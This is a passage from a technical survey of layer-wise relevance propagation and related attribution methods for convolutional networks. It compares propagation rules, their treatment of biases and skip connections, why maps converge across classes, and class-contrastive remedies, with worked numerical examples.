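| Basic | $z_{jk}/z_k$ | 4 | 2 | −5 | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 1$ | $z_{jk}/(z_k + \epsilon)$ | 2 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | $(z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+)/\sum_l (z_{lk} + \gamma z_{lk}^+)$ | 1.14 | 0.57 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | $\alpha z_{jk}^+/\sum_l z_{lk}^+ - \beta z_{jk}^-/\sum_l z_{lk}^-$ | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 | 1 |
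| Positive-only (z+) | $z_{jk}^+/\sum_l z_{lk}^+$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat | $1/n$ for $n$ inputs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

When positive and negative contributions partly cancel, the basic rule keeps both, so an output of 1 can be assigned scores of +6 and −5. When this happens in many layers, the map ends up with large positive and negative scores side by side, which provide little information about the image.

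The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator (or subtracts it if $z_k$ is negative). This multiplies everything a unit passes on by $z_k/(z_k + \epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 1$, a unit with a total of 1 loses half of its relevance and a unit with a total of 99 loses 1%. The rule therefore removes relevance that arrives through weak or contradictory units, which produce much of the noise. It keeps the ratio of positive to negative evidence within each unit, but it does not conserve total relevance, and a very large $\epsilon$ absorbs almost all of it.

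The gamma rule preserves total relevance and gives positive contributions more weight. Negative contributions still count, but less, and the result approaches that of the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ increases.

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately, and conservation requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Some papers, including the original one, write a plus sign before $\beta$ and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so $\alpha = 2$ goes with $\beta = -1$ there instead of $\beta = 1$. The rule fixes the amount of negative relevance in advance, regardless of how strong the negative evidence was. If the third contribution in the example were −0.01 instead of −5, the output would be 5.99, and with $\alpha = 2$ the third input would still receive −5.99 when the relevance equals the output. The basic rule would give it −0.01.

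*Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) shows the effect on whole maps, using a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Gradient times input made 38% of the total relevance negative, far more than the share of pixels that plausibly counted against the digit. With $\alpha = 2$, the negative share was 5%, and negative relevance appeared in sensible places such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With $\alpha = 3$, the negative share rose to 30%, and the negative relevance looked random.

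Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule, which ignores inhibitory inputs. Its maps are smooth and stable, but they can look very similar for different classes.

### Convolution, pooling and pixels

In a convolutional layer, the inputs of a unit are the patch under the filter in all channels, so its relevance returns to that patch only. A lower unit in the interior of the image lies under nine positions of a 3×3 filter with a stride of 1. If the layer has 64 filters, the unit collects 9 × 64 = 576 shares. To compute them together, a program can rewrite the positive-only rule as

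$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}^+ \, \frac{R_k}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}^+}.$$

To pass relevance back through a layer, the method runs the layer forwards with the negative weights set to zero, divides each upper unit's relevance by the result, sends these quotients through the layer's ordinary backward pass, and multiplies by each lower unit's activation $a_j$. A complete map therefore takes about as much computation as a gradient, and Samek and colleagues report speeds of hundreds of maps per second on a GPU.

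Average pooling is a convolution with equal positive weights, so the same rules apply. If a window holds the values 6, 3, 1 and 0 and its output has a relevance of 10, the units receive relevances of 6, 3, 1 and 0. For max pooling, the usual choice is to give all 10 to the first unit, which has the largest value. This matches the forward pass, but when the two largest values are almost equal, a tiny change can move all the relevance from one unit to the other. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend building networks with sum pooling, where relevance is divided proportionally and the division changes smoothly with the values.

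The first layer needs a rule of its own, because its inputs are pixels and not outputs of ReLUs. Pixels can be negative after normalisation, and a value of zero can mean black, which is as much a part of the image as white. For pixels between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, the $z^B$ rule uses the shares

$$\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}, \qquad q_{ij} = w_{ij}^+\,(x_i - l_i) + w_{ij}^-\,(x_i - h_i).$$

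Only the first term of $q_{ij}$ remains when the weight is positive, and it is large for bright pixels, while a negative weight leaves only the second term, which is large for dark pixels. No share is negative. The filter with weights 1 and −1 outputs 1 at an edge from white (1) to black (0). The basic rule gives all the relevance to the white pixel, since the black one contributed −1 × 0 = 0. The $z^B$ rule gives each pixel half, which is more sensible because the filter responds to the difference between them.

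If the inputs have no fixed range, the $w^2$ rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ij}^2/\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2$. Like the flat rule, it ignores the input values, so it shows only where the filter has large weights.

### Why different layers get different rules

Early applications used one rule for every layer. Later ones usually combine several, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the common pattern. The fully connected layers near the output use the epsilon rule with a small $\epsilon$, or the basic rule. The convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha$ equal to 1 or 2, and the first layer uses the flat rule or the $z^B$ rule.

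The signs of relevance matter most near the output. A network distinguishes cats from dogs partly through negative weights from cat features to the "dog" logit, and a rule that discards or standardises negative evidence there loses this distinction. A logit can also be negative, in which case the alpha-beta rule can reverse the sign of the whole map. Noise is a smaller problem near the output because relevance has passed through few layers.

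Further down, the network has many convolutional layers in a row, and positive and negative contributions cancel in each. Samek and colleagues argue that this makes each pixel's separate effect hard to identify, and that it is more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions. A combination of rules can still produce negative scores in the final map, because negative evidence has already affected the relevance coming from the upper layers.

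Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared single propagation rules with combinations of rules on an image of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, using VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Each single rule highlighted much the same areas for both classes, while the combinations separated the two animals. On two large image collections, the combinations also located objects better than a single rule did.

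The best rule depends on the test, however. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) tested rules by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant. By this measure, a single epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 1$ identified the important pixels better than a single alpha-beta rule on both ImageNet and the scene photographs of MIT Places. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to set.

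### Spreading relevance evenly below a chosen layer

The flat rule can also replace the other rules in several layers at once. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) introduced a cut-off point below which each unit spreads its relevance evenly over its inputs, so only the receptive fields affect where it goes. Above the cut-off, relevance follows the network's computation.

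Older classifiers describe an image by summaries of small patches. It is often unclear how a summary depends on single pixels, so earlier work spread the summary's relevance evenly over the patch. The 2016 paper adopts this step as an option for convolutional networks.

In the five-input example, a cut-off at the hidden layer keeps the hidden relevances of 5, 1 and 1 and spreads each evenly over three inputs. This gives the map (5, 6, 7, 2, 1)/3. Unlike the fully flat map, it shows that most of the relevance came from the left. But the second input, which was zero, scores higher than the first, which was 4, and the peak has moved to the third input, where the three receptive fields overlap.

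The choice of cut-off involves a trade-off between detail and overview. In a network that Bach and colleagues trained to recognise 20 kinds of object, maps without a cut-off showed local cues, such as the hard edges of cutlery for "dining table". Coarser maps showed which part of the image was most relevant to the network's output, such as the lower half of cars or the faces of dogs. In VGG-16, moving the cut-off from the bottom to the top of the convolutional layers changed the map for "tiger cat" from the fur pattern to a rough patch around the animal.

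Anyone describing the size of a highlighted region therefore has to say where the cut-off is. A broad patch can mean that the network used a broad area, or only that the units at the cut-off have broad receptive fields. Where kernels have a stride of 2, even spreading also produces the uneven path counts that cause checkerboard patterns. Even spreading is unsuitable for fully connected layers because every unit there receives input from the whole image, so spreading its relevance evenly gives a uniform map.

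### The deep Taylor justification

Bach and colleagues chose the first rules because they conserved relevance and gave sensible maps. Montavon and colleagues then looked for a derivation. They started from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value and slope there. If the reference $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

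and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one pixel. A good root would be the same image with only the object removed. For a whole network, such a root is hard to find, and the approximation can be poor.

Deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate Taylor expansion for each unit. It treats the relevance of unit $k$ as $R_k = a_k c_k$, where $a_k$ is the unit's activation and $c_k$ is a positive constant. As a function of the layer below, $R_k$ is then a ReLU multiplied by a constant. A ReLU is linear wherever it is active, so the expansion is exact there, and the only remaining choice is the root.

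The unit with contributions 4, 2 and −5 shows how a root leads to a rule. If the inhibitory input stays fixed and the two excitatory inputs shrink by the same factor, the output reaches zero when they are at 5/6 of their original values, since 6 × 5/6 = 5. Their contributions have then fallen by 4/6 and 2/6, which match the positive-only rule's shares of 0.67 and 0.33. Shrinking all three inputs towards zero gives the basic rule, and stopping part of the way gives the epsilon rule. Samek and colleagues explain the basic rule's noise by the distance between its reference point and the actual input, which brings irrelevant differences into the comparison.

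The derivation relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that biases are zero or negative, because a unit with a positive bias may stay active after all its excitatory inputs are gone. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends imposing it as a constraint. The second is that the factor $c_k$ stays roughly constant when the units below change. This is plausible for wide layers, where summing over many units dilutes the influence of any one of them, but it is not proven. It fails in the three-input unit, where raising the first input from 2 to 3 raises that input's own factor from 1/3 to 3/4.

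The flat rule and the alpha-beta rule with $\beta > 0$ have no such derivation. Even for the rules that do, the derivation replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a root. It shows what the input is being compared with, but not that this comparison is the right one.

### Biases and normalisation

With the basic rule, the inputs of unit $k$ together receive $R_k(1 - b_k/z_k)$. A positive bias absorbs relevance and a negative one adds it. Bach and colleagues mention the option of distributing the bias's share among the inputs. This restores the total but credits pixels for something that does not depend on the image.

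Batch normalisation makes biases more important. During training, this layer standardises each channel using the mean and spread over a batch of images. Afterwards it is a fixed scaling and shift, $y = s(x - \mu)/\sigma + t$. The common approach is to merge it with the preceding convolution before applying LRP. This multiplies the weights by $s/\sigma$ and changes the bias from $b$ to $s(b - \mu)/\sigma + t$.

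Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 2, and the normalisation subtracts 4, so the output is 1. If the normalisation is merged into the convolution, the basic rule assigns 3 and 2 to the inputs and −4 to the bias, so the inputs receive five times the unit's relevance. A program that passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged gives the inputs 0.6 and 0.4. This conserves relevance, but the map doesn't show that the shift cancelled most of the signal. The positive-only rule gives 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases because it leaves out negative biases, though a positive bias would still receive a share.

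Some older networks normalise each unit by the activity of its neighbours. This normalisation depends on the image, so it cannot be merged into fixed weights. Binder and colleagues expanded it in a Taylor series, so that neighbours that suppress a unit can receive relevance of the opposite sign. Compared with ignoring the normalisation, this lowered the area under the pixel-replacement curve (lower is better) from 37.1 to 35.5 for the epsilon rule on the small images of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gain was large for the epsilon rule with $\epsilon$ at 0.01 or 1, but there was no gain for the alpha-beta rule.

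Small denominators can also make relevance unstable. Contributions of 4, 2 and −5.9 sum to 0.1, so dividing by the sum would turn a relevance of 1 into 40, 20 and −59. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, regard this as the main drawback of LRP and remove the division by the sum. Their rule multiplies each contribution by the relevance above it and divides only by the number of inputs. It then weights each unit by the fraction of the next layer that it feeds. The rule has no parameter to set, and the total relevance matches the output only up to a factor.

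This diagnosis is only partly right. When the basic rule applies throughout and the denominator includes the bias, a unit with a total of 0.1 has proportionally small relevance, so the two small values cancel in the division. In that case, the noise comes from the gradient. Small denominators do harm when the program leaves the bias out of the denominator, or when a different rule further up means that relevance is no longer proportional to activation.

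Removing the division also has a drawback, because every activation along a path now multiplies the score. In the five-input example, if each convolution counts as one layer, the first and third inputs receive relevance in the ratio 20:21, compared with 4:3 under the basic rule.

### Skip connections

Where a skip connection adds a block's input $x$ to the output $F(x)$ of its convolutions, LRP divides the relevance of the sum between the two paths. It passes the convolutional path's share back through that path's layers, then adds it to the skip connection's share at the start of the block. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes this addition as the standard procedure.

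The division itself is less settled. Suppose a unit has $x = 3$ and $F(x) = -2$, so the sum is 1, and its relevance is 1. The basic rule gives the skip connection 3 and the convolutional path −2. This is accurate but amplifies relevance, and ResNet-50 has 16 such additions in a row. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, tried two alternatives. One gives each path half. The other divides by absolute size:

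$$R_{\text{skip}} = \frac{|x|}{|x| + |F(x)|}\, R, \qquad R_{\text{conv}} = \frac{|F(x)|}{|x| + |F(x)|}\, R.$$

For $x = 3$ and $F(x) = -2$, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The two shares always add up to the original relevance, and neither can exceed it. However, the split ignores sign, so the convolutional path receives positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. The positive-only rule, which Otsuki and colleagues use in the other layers, then passes this relevance to the inputs that raised the path's output, although the output was negative.

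The variants were compared on ImageNet with a score that is higher when revealing a map's top pixels first quickly raises the class probability and deleting them first quickly lowers it. Dividing relevance in proportion to absolute size scored 0.545, and dividing it equally scored 0.517. Sending no relevance through skip connections that only copy their input scored 0.510.

Otsuki and colleagues round the finished map to eight levels, and this step made a larger difference. Without it, one variant's score fell from 0.510 to 0.376, about the same as the 0.371 of Grad-CAM, a common method that weights the last feature maps by their average gradients. The score depends only on the order of the pixels, and rounding can only create ties, so the gain must come from the order in which the test handles tied pixels, not from better information about which pixels matter.

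On 100 images, the relevance at each of three depths of the network added up to the output, as intended. Since the shares add up to 1 at every step, this confirms that the program is correct but not that the relevance is assigned to the right places. Rounding the map also changes its total.

Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, also divide relevance among the inputs to an addition according to their absolute size, as part of a more general system called DynamicLRP. Most LRP software needs a rule for each type of layer and has to be adapted to each new architecture. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and follows the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for computing gradients.

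This record lacks some of the values that LRP needs. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the software does not store $a$ and $b$, but LRP can't divide the relevance without them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$, and then completes the postponed steps. The rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. In a test that altered pixels in order of relevance, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on VGG-16, compared with 1.69 for specialised software. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so this result does not show whether dividing relevance according to absolute size is right for convolutional residual networks.

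## Why relevance gathers at detected features

Relevance maps of trained classifiers are usually bright at a few features, such as an eye or a wheel, and dark over smooth surroundings. Four conditions together would produce this pattern: units with zero output receive no relevance, trained filters output zero in most locations, max pooling passes relevance only to the largest unit in each window, and convolution passes relevance only to the patch under the filter. Whether each condition holds depends on the propagation rule or the network, and even if all four hold, the bright features may be only weakly related to the chosen output.

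### Silent units

Most LRP rules multiply by the activation $a_j$, so an inactive unit gets zero relevance and a strongly active unit gets more than a weakly active one. The table compares these rules with methods that treat activation differently. Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method for projecting activity back to the image, sets negative backward signals to zero at each ReLU but ignores whether the unit was active. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient and also sets negative backward signals to zero.

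| Method | Passes a score through a silent unit | Passes more through a stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta, positive-only | No | Yes |
| Basic or epsilon, with the bias shared equally | A little | Yes |
| Flat, $w^2$ | Yes | No |
| Gradient | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No |
| Deconvolution | Yes | No |

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) uses the formula in the second row for a text classifier. The formula splits the bias and a stabilising constant of 0.01 equally among the inputs' contributions. With 800 inputs, a silent unit's share of the relevance is tiny unless the bias is large or the other contributions nearly cancel.

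An attribution map can be independent of the image if the method ignores activations. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a handwritten-digit network that has no pooling layers. The network's LRP maps followed the slant of each digit, while deconvolution produced the same pattern for every image because it used only the weights. In networks with max pooling, deconvolution also uses a record of which unit in each pooling region had the largest activation, so its maps depend partly on the image.

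### Where trained filters are silent

A filter with random weights centred on zero responds to about half of all patches, whatever they show, so widespread inactivity must come from training. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that trained filters point in a narrow range of directions. This leaves "dead zones", sets of patches that activate none of the filters. For example, first-layer filters that detect edges mostly don't respond to patches without edges.

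They tested this on VGG-16 by loading the trained weights up to a certain layer and leaving the later layers random. In guided backpropagation maps of a cat photograph, more of the image disappeared with each group of convolutional layers they loaded. Loading the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. The experiment is only indirect evidence for the dead zones, because it shows what disappears from a map and doesn't count silent units.

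Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, found a similar loss in VGG-16. The maps of a bird photograph showed the surrounding leaves and branches when the network had random weights, but not when it had trained weights. The branches reappeared when the backward pass started from the activations of a middle layer instead of the output, so early layers respond to the branches and later layers drop them. Colour had already disappeared in the lowest layers. The description of features as inactive at most locations therefore fits the later layers better than the early ones.

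### Winners in images and texts

Average pooling spreads relevance over several units in each window, and so does any max-pooling rule that divides relevance among them. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found sharper relevance maps for VGG-16 than for GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and attributed the difference to GoogLeNet's average pooling layers. However, the networks differ in many other ways, and the paper also reports that zero padding distorted GoogLeNet's maps.

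Text is a simpler case. Arras and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The network reads up to 400 words, each represented by 300 numbers. Each of its 800 filters slides over the text, covering two neighbouring words at a time. Max pooling keeps only each filter's largest response in the whole document, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of these 800 values for each topic.

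In the backward pass, each filter's relevance goes only to the window where its activation was highest, and then to the two words in that window. In a post about space, relevance fell on a few meaningful words. A linear classifier based on word counts, which was about equally accurate, also gave high scores to "the", "is" and "of". Arras and colleagues attribute the sparse map to max pooling.

Max pooling alone cannot explain why the map is sparse, though. A text of 400 words has 399 windows. If each of the 800 filters responded most strongly to a random window, about 87% of the windows would produce the strongest response for at least one filter. For the map to be sparse, training must lead many filters to respond most strongly to the same few windows, or lead the final layer to give most of these strongest responses little weight.

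The winning windows are also the same for every topic. The maps for "medicine" and "space" therefore use the same words, apart from the small shares of bias, and differ only in how the final layer weights them.

### How local convolution is

Relevance can't leave a unit's theoretical receptive field under any rule, but this is a weak limit in deep layers. A unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a field 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The paths inside the field are concentrated near its centre. Counting them with the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 26 pixels, so most paths end within roughly 50 pixels of the centre in each direction.

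Fully connected layers remove the limit because each unit receives input from the whole image. Their relevance can still concentrate in a small area if only a few locations are active.

### The scooter and the empty street

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares two maps of a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity map was noisy and had high values on the empty street, while the relevance map highlighted only parts of the scooter.

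Their explanation begins with a linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$. Pixel $p$ contributes $w_p x_p$, which is zero when $x_p$ is zero, while its squared sensitivity is $w_p^2$ whatever the pixel's value. In the photograph, the scooter score is sensitive to the street's pixels because motorbike-like structures placed there would raise it. But adding such structures is a large change, and a gradient describes only the effect of very small ones.

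Weakly active units are a better explanation. Suppose the filter with weights 1 and −1 covers two street pixels with values 5 and 4.9 at one position, and a strong edge with values 5 and 0 at another. If the same positive factor, say 1, connects the units at both positions to the output, each unit's relevance equals its activation.

| | Street (5, 4.9) | Edge (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0.1 | 5 |
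| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Basic rule | 5, −4.9 | 5, 0 |
| Positive-only rule | 0.1, 0 | 5, 0 |

The gradient is the same in both places because a ReLU passes it on in full however weak the response. The positive-only rule gives the edge 50 times as much relevance as the street. The scooter map used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, which would give the two street pixels relevances of 0.2 and −0.1.

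A rule that only divides up the output's value can therefore still leave relevance on the street. The basic rule does this, giving the brighter street pixel the same score as the bright side of the edge. Its scores cancel only when they are added over a region, so a clean background in the map requires a rule that also limits the pairs of opposite scores.

The difference also appears across whole datasets. In 2015, Samek and colleagues compared the average JPEG file size of maps for ImageNet photographs and found 22 kilobytes for sensitivity, 18 for deconvolution and 13 for LRP. A smaller file means a simpler map, though a simpler map can still be wrong.

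### How positive-only propagation forgets the output

Positive-only steps limit cancelling pairs, but *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that repeating them can erase the information about which output the map is meant to explain.

Each layer's step is a multiplication by a matrix $Z_l^+$ with no negative entries, so the map is

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v,$$

where $v$ is the relevance at the top. The matrices depend on the image and the weights, while the chosen class enters only through $v$.

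Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/3 to the other. The map for "cat" starts with (1, 0) and the map for "dog" with (0, 1). After one layer, the cat's relevance is (2/3, 1/3), after two (5/9, 4/9) and after three (14/27, 13/27). The dog's relevance after three layers is (13/27, 14/27), so the two maps are almost the same.

Now suppose each unit passes 2 times its relevance to the unit directly below and −1 times its relevance to the other, which also conserves the total. The cat's relevance becomes (2, −1), then (5, −4), then (14, −13). After the same three steps, the dog's is (−13, 14). Negative shares keep the two classes' relevance scores distinct, but they also produce the large scores of opposite sign that make the basic rule noisy.

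Under certain conditions, a product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix $c\gamma^T$ as more matrices are multiplied. Multiplying this matrix by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^T v)$, which is a fixed pattern $c$ scaled by a single number. The class can then change only the map's brightness, which display software usually rescales.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely real networks follow it. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both and computed the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. All the methods they tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 in some setting. With the positive-only rule, even a six-layer network had a median cosine above 0.999999. In VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat"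 and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical.

For convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each location. A value near 1 therefore shows that the mixture of channels at that location no longer depends on the layers above, though the total relevance there still may. Convolutions with overlapping kernels make the whole map converge too, but more slowly than fully connected layers do.

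Several methods escape:

- The gradient, gradient times input and the basic rule keep negative terms. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients, escapes for the same reason.
- DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input. It separates positive and negative parts but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, it converged as well.
- Occlusion has no backward pass, so the problem cannot arise.
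- The alpha-beta rule escapes only with large parameters. It still converges with $\alpha = 2$. With $\alpha = 5$ it converges less in VGG-16 but considerably in ResNet-50, and larger values make the map noisy.

Combining rules partly helps. With the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below, changing the target class can shift relevance from one area of the image to another. This is consistent with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that such combinations separate a cat from a dog in the same picture. But the details within each area hardly change, because they come from the converging layers. ResNet-50 benefits less because it has only one fully connected layer and its last convolutional maps are 7 by 7 units, so a few 3-wide kernels already mix most of the image.

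A bright eye in a positive-only map is therefore good evidence that the network detected something there, but weak evidence that the eye mattered more for this class than for another.

### Guided backpropagation and image reconstruction

Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about guided backpropagation using a different method. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, the attribution map approximates the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

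A patch with the values (2, 0) activates the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) but not (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). If both active filters receive the same positive weight in the backward pass, say 1, their weighted sum is (2, 0), which is the patch itself. Every active filter has a positive dot product with the patch, so their components in the patch's direction add up, while the other components cancel. The plain gradient might instead give the first filter a weight of 1 and the second −1, and the sum would then be (0, 2), which is unrelated to the patch.

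Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights. The remaining weights vary, but the variation averages out over many random filters. Local connections matter because small patches need fewer filters for this averaging. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the image better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

In a trained network, the dead zones remove parts of the picture, leaving mostly edges and texture. Heat on an outline may show only that the image has an outline and that early filters respond to it. Nie and colleagues also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

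Zheng and colleagues extended the reconstruction argument to the positive-only rule. They argue that both methods discard terms that would make the backward signal differ from the activations, so the signal comes to resemble each layer's activations in turn and finally the image. In VGG-16, the map became steadily more similar to the image as either method replaced the gradient in more layers, from the top down. They conclude that such maps show the information the network used rather than a score for each pixel, but similarity to the image does not establish that the network used that information for the chosen class.

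They also present an experiment against the convergence theory, which in their reading predicts that the maps would not change if the upper layers' weights were randomized or mostly deleted. Randomizing the weights left the maps largely intact, but deleting most of them removed much of the maps' content. This is not a strong objection, because they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and a matrix with so few connections may violate the theorem's conditions or mix relevance too slowly to converge.

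Zheng and colleagues also found that starting from only the most active tenth of a high layer's units gave almost the same map as starting from the least active tenth. They take this as evidence that large activations do not determine the map. The result also fits the convergence theory well, since a fixed pattern $c$ would appear regardless of the starting point.

Sarpong and Commey list failing sanity checks as the typical failure of methods that modify backpropagation, with guided backpropagation as their example. These checks test whether a map changes when the network's weights change.

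### The same heat for different classes

Gu and colleagues showed the problem on photographs containing both zebras and elephants. With the positive-only rule, VGG-16's maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals. They said the ReLUs and pooling layers caused this by letting relevance reach the same units whatever the class. This can't be the main reason, because the basic rule also sends relevance only to active units and pooling winners, yet its maps differ between classes.

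Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for everything except the target class and subtracts it:

$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{other}}).$$

The second map starts with the same total relevance. One version divides this total equally among the other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. The pattern common to both maps cancels, and the zebra map then highlights only zebras.

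In the two-unit example, subtracting the dog's map from the cat's map gives (1/27, −1/27), so the class information was still there, but very weak. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. Subtraction also changes the map from one that shows how the zebra logit divides among the pixels to one that shows what favours "zebra" over the alternatives.

Another weakness is treating all other classes equally, so that a class present in the picture, such as "elephant", counts no more than an absent one, such as "teapot". Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, weight each class by its probability. The target $t$ starts with $p_t(1-p_t)$ and every other class $n$ with $-p_t p_n$. If "zebra" has a probability of 0.6, "elephant" 0.3 and all the others together 0.1, the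 starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. They sum to zero, and "elephant" receives most of the negative relevance.

Iwana and colleagues then made maps for the second most probable class and masked the brightest spot. With ordinary LRP, masking raised the probability of that class, which suggests that the spot lay on the main object. With their own method, masking lowered it the most. The method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was so minor that other classes overwhelmed it.

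Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a similar experiment with Grad-CAM and related methods, using a bird classifier. For images with two plausible species, the ordinary maps were much alike, while the probability-weighted maps were nearly complementary. Subtracting an equally weighted average over all other classes changed almost nothing. The probability weighting itself partly produces the complementary look, since with two dominant classes each map is roughly the negative of the other.

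A masking test gives better evidence. Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions that favoured the second species and blurred the rest. The second species' probability relative to the first rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM maps, and to 0.76 with the weighted maps.

Grad-CAM does not multiply positive matrices layer by layer, so convergence cannot explain why its maps for different classes are alike. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested five methods of this family on four convolutional architectures and two datasets. It compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes, and counted a method as class-sensitive if the median overlap was significantly below half. Most of the methods failed this test. Some of the overlap may be correct, because a network can use the same dog as evidence for both "terrier" and "poodle". The paper also proposes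 a method that removes from each class's gradient the part it shares with classes commonly confused with it. This method reduced the overlap and usually identified influential pixels about as well as the existing methods.

Another approach, *concept relevance propagation*, isolates a single channel by blocking all other channels of a chosen layer during the backward pass. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that predicts properties of cell types from DNA, and compares one channel's maps across cell types. Below the chosen layer, the cell type can change only how much weight each of the channel's positions gets. The details around each position depend on the input and the channel.

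## Which pixels drive one location of a feature map

A unit's instance-specific receptive field is its attribution map for one particular image. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, define it as

$$\mathrm{field}_z(I) = \{(p,\; A(p \mid z, I)) : p \in I\},$$

where $z$ is the unit's value on image $I$, $p$ is a pixel and $A$ is the score that an attribution method gives to the pixel. The definition leaves the method open, so the same unit can have different fields under different methods.

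When ResNet-50 processes a 224-pixel photograph of a dog on a lawn, its last feature map is 7 by 7 units. The theoretical receptive field of the map's middle location is 427 pixels wide and covers the whole photograph. The location's effective receptive field is roughly a bell curve around the middle of the image, with a standard deviation near 64 pixels, and would be the same for a photograph of a different subject. The instance-specific field might be bright at the dog's ear, 50 pixels from the middle, and dark on the lawn between the middle and the ear.

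In the five-input network with two 3-wide layers and equal weights, the output's effective field is (1, 2, 3, 2, 1) for every input. For the input (4, 0, 1, 0, 0), the basic LRP rule gives an instance-specific field of (4, 0, 3, 0, 0).

Each location in a feature map has one unit per channel, so a location in ResNet-50's last feature map has 2,048 units. An attribution map can explain one of these units or all of them at once, and the two maps can look different.

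### A coarse cell and the pixels beneath it

Class activation mapping (CAM) and related methods score each location, or cell, of the last feature map and then enlarge this coarse grid of scores to the size of the image, without tracing anything back to the pixels.

CAM suits networks that average each feature map over its locations and compute the logits as weighted sums of the averages. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of cells and $w_k^c$ the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit is

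$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c\, A_k(i,j),$$

and CAM uses the inner sum as the cell's score:

$$M_{\text{CAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c\, A_k(i,j).$$

CAM divides the logit exactly among the cells, because the cells' scores add up to the logit, apart from the bias and the factor $1/Z$.

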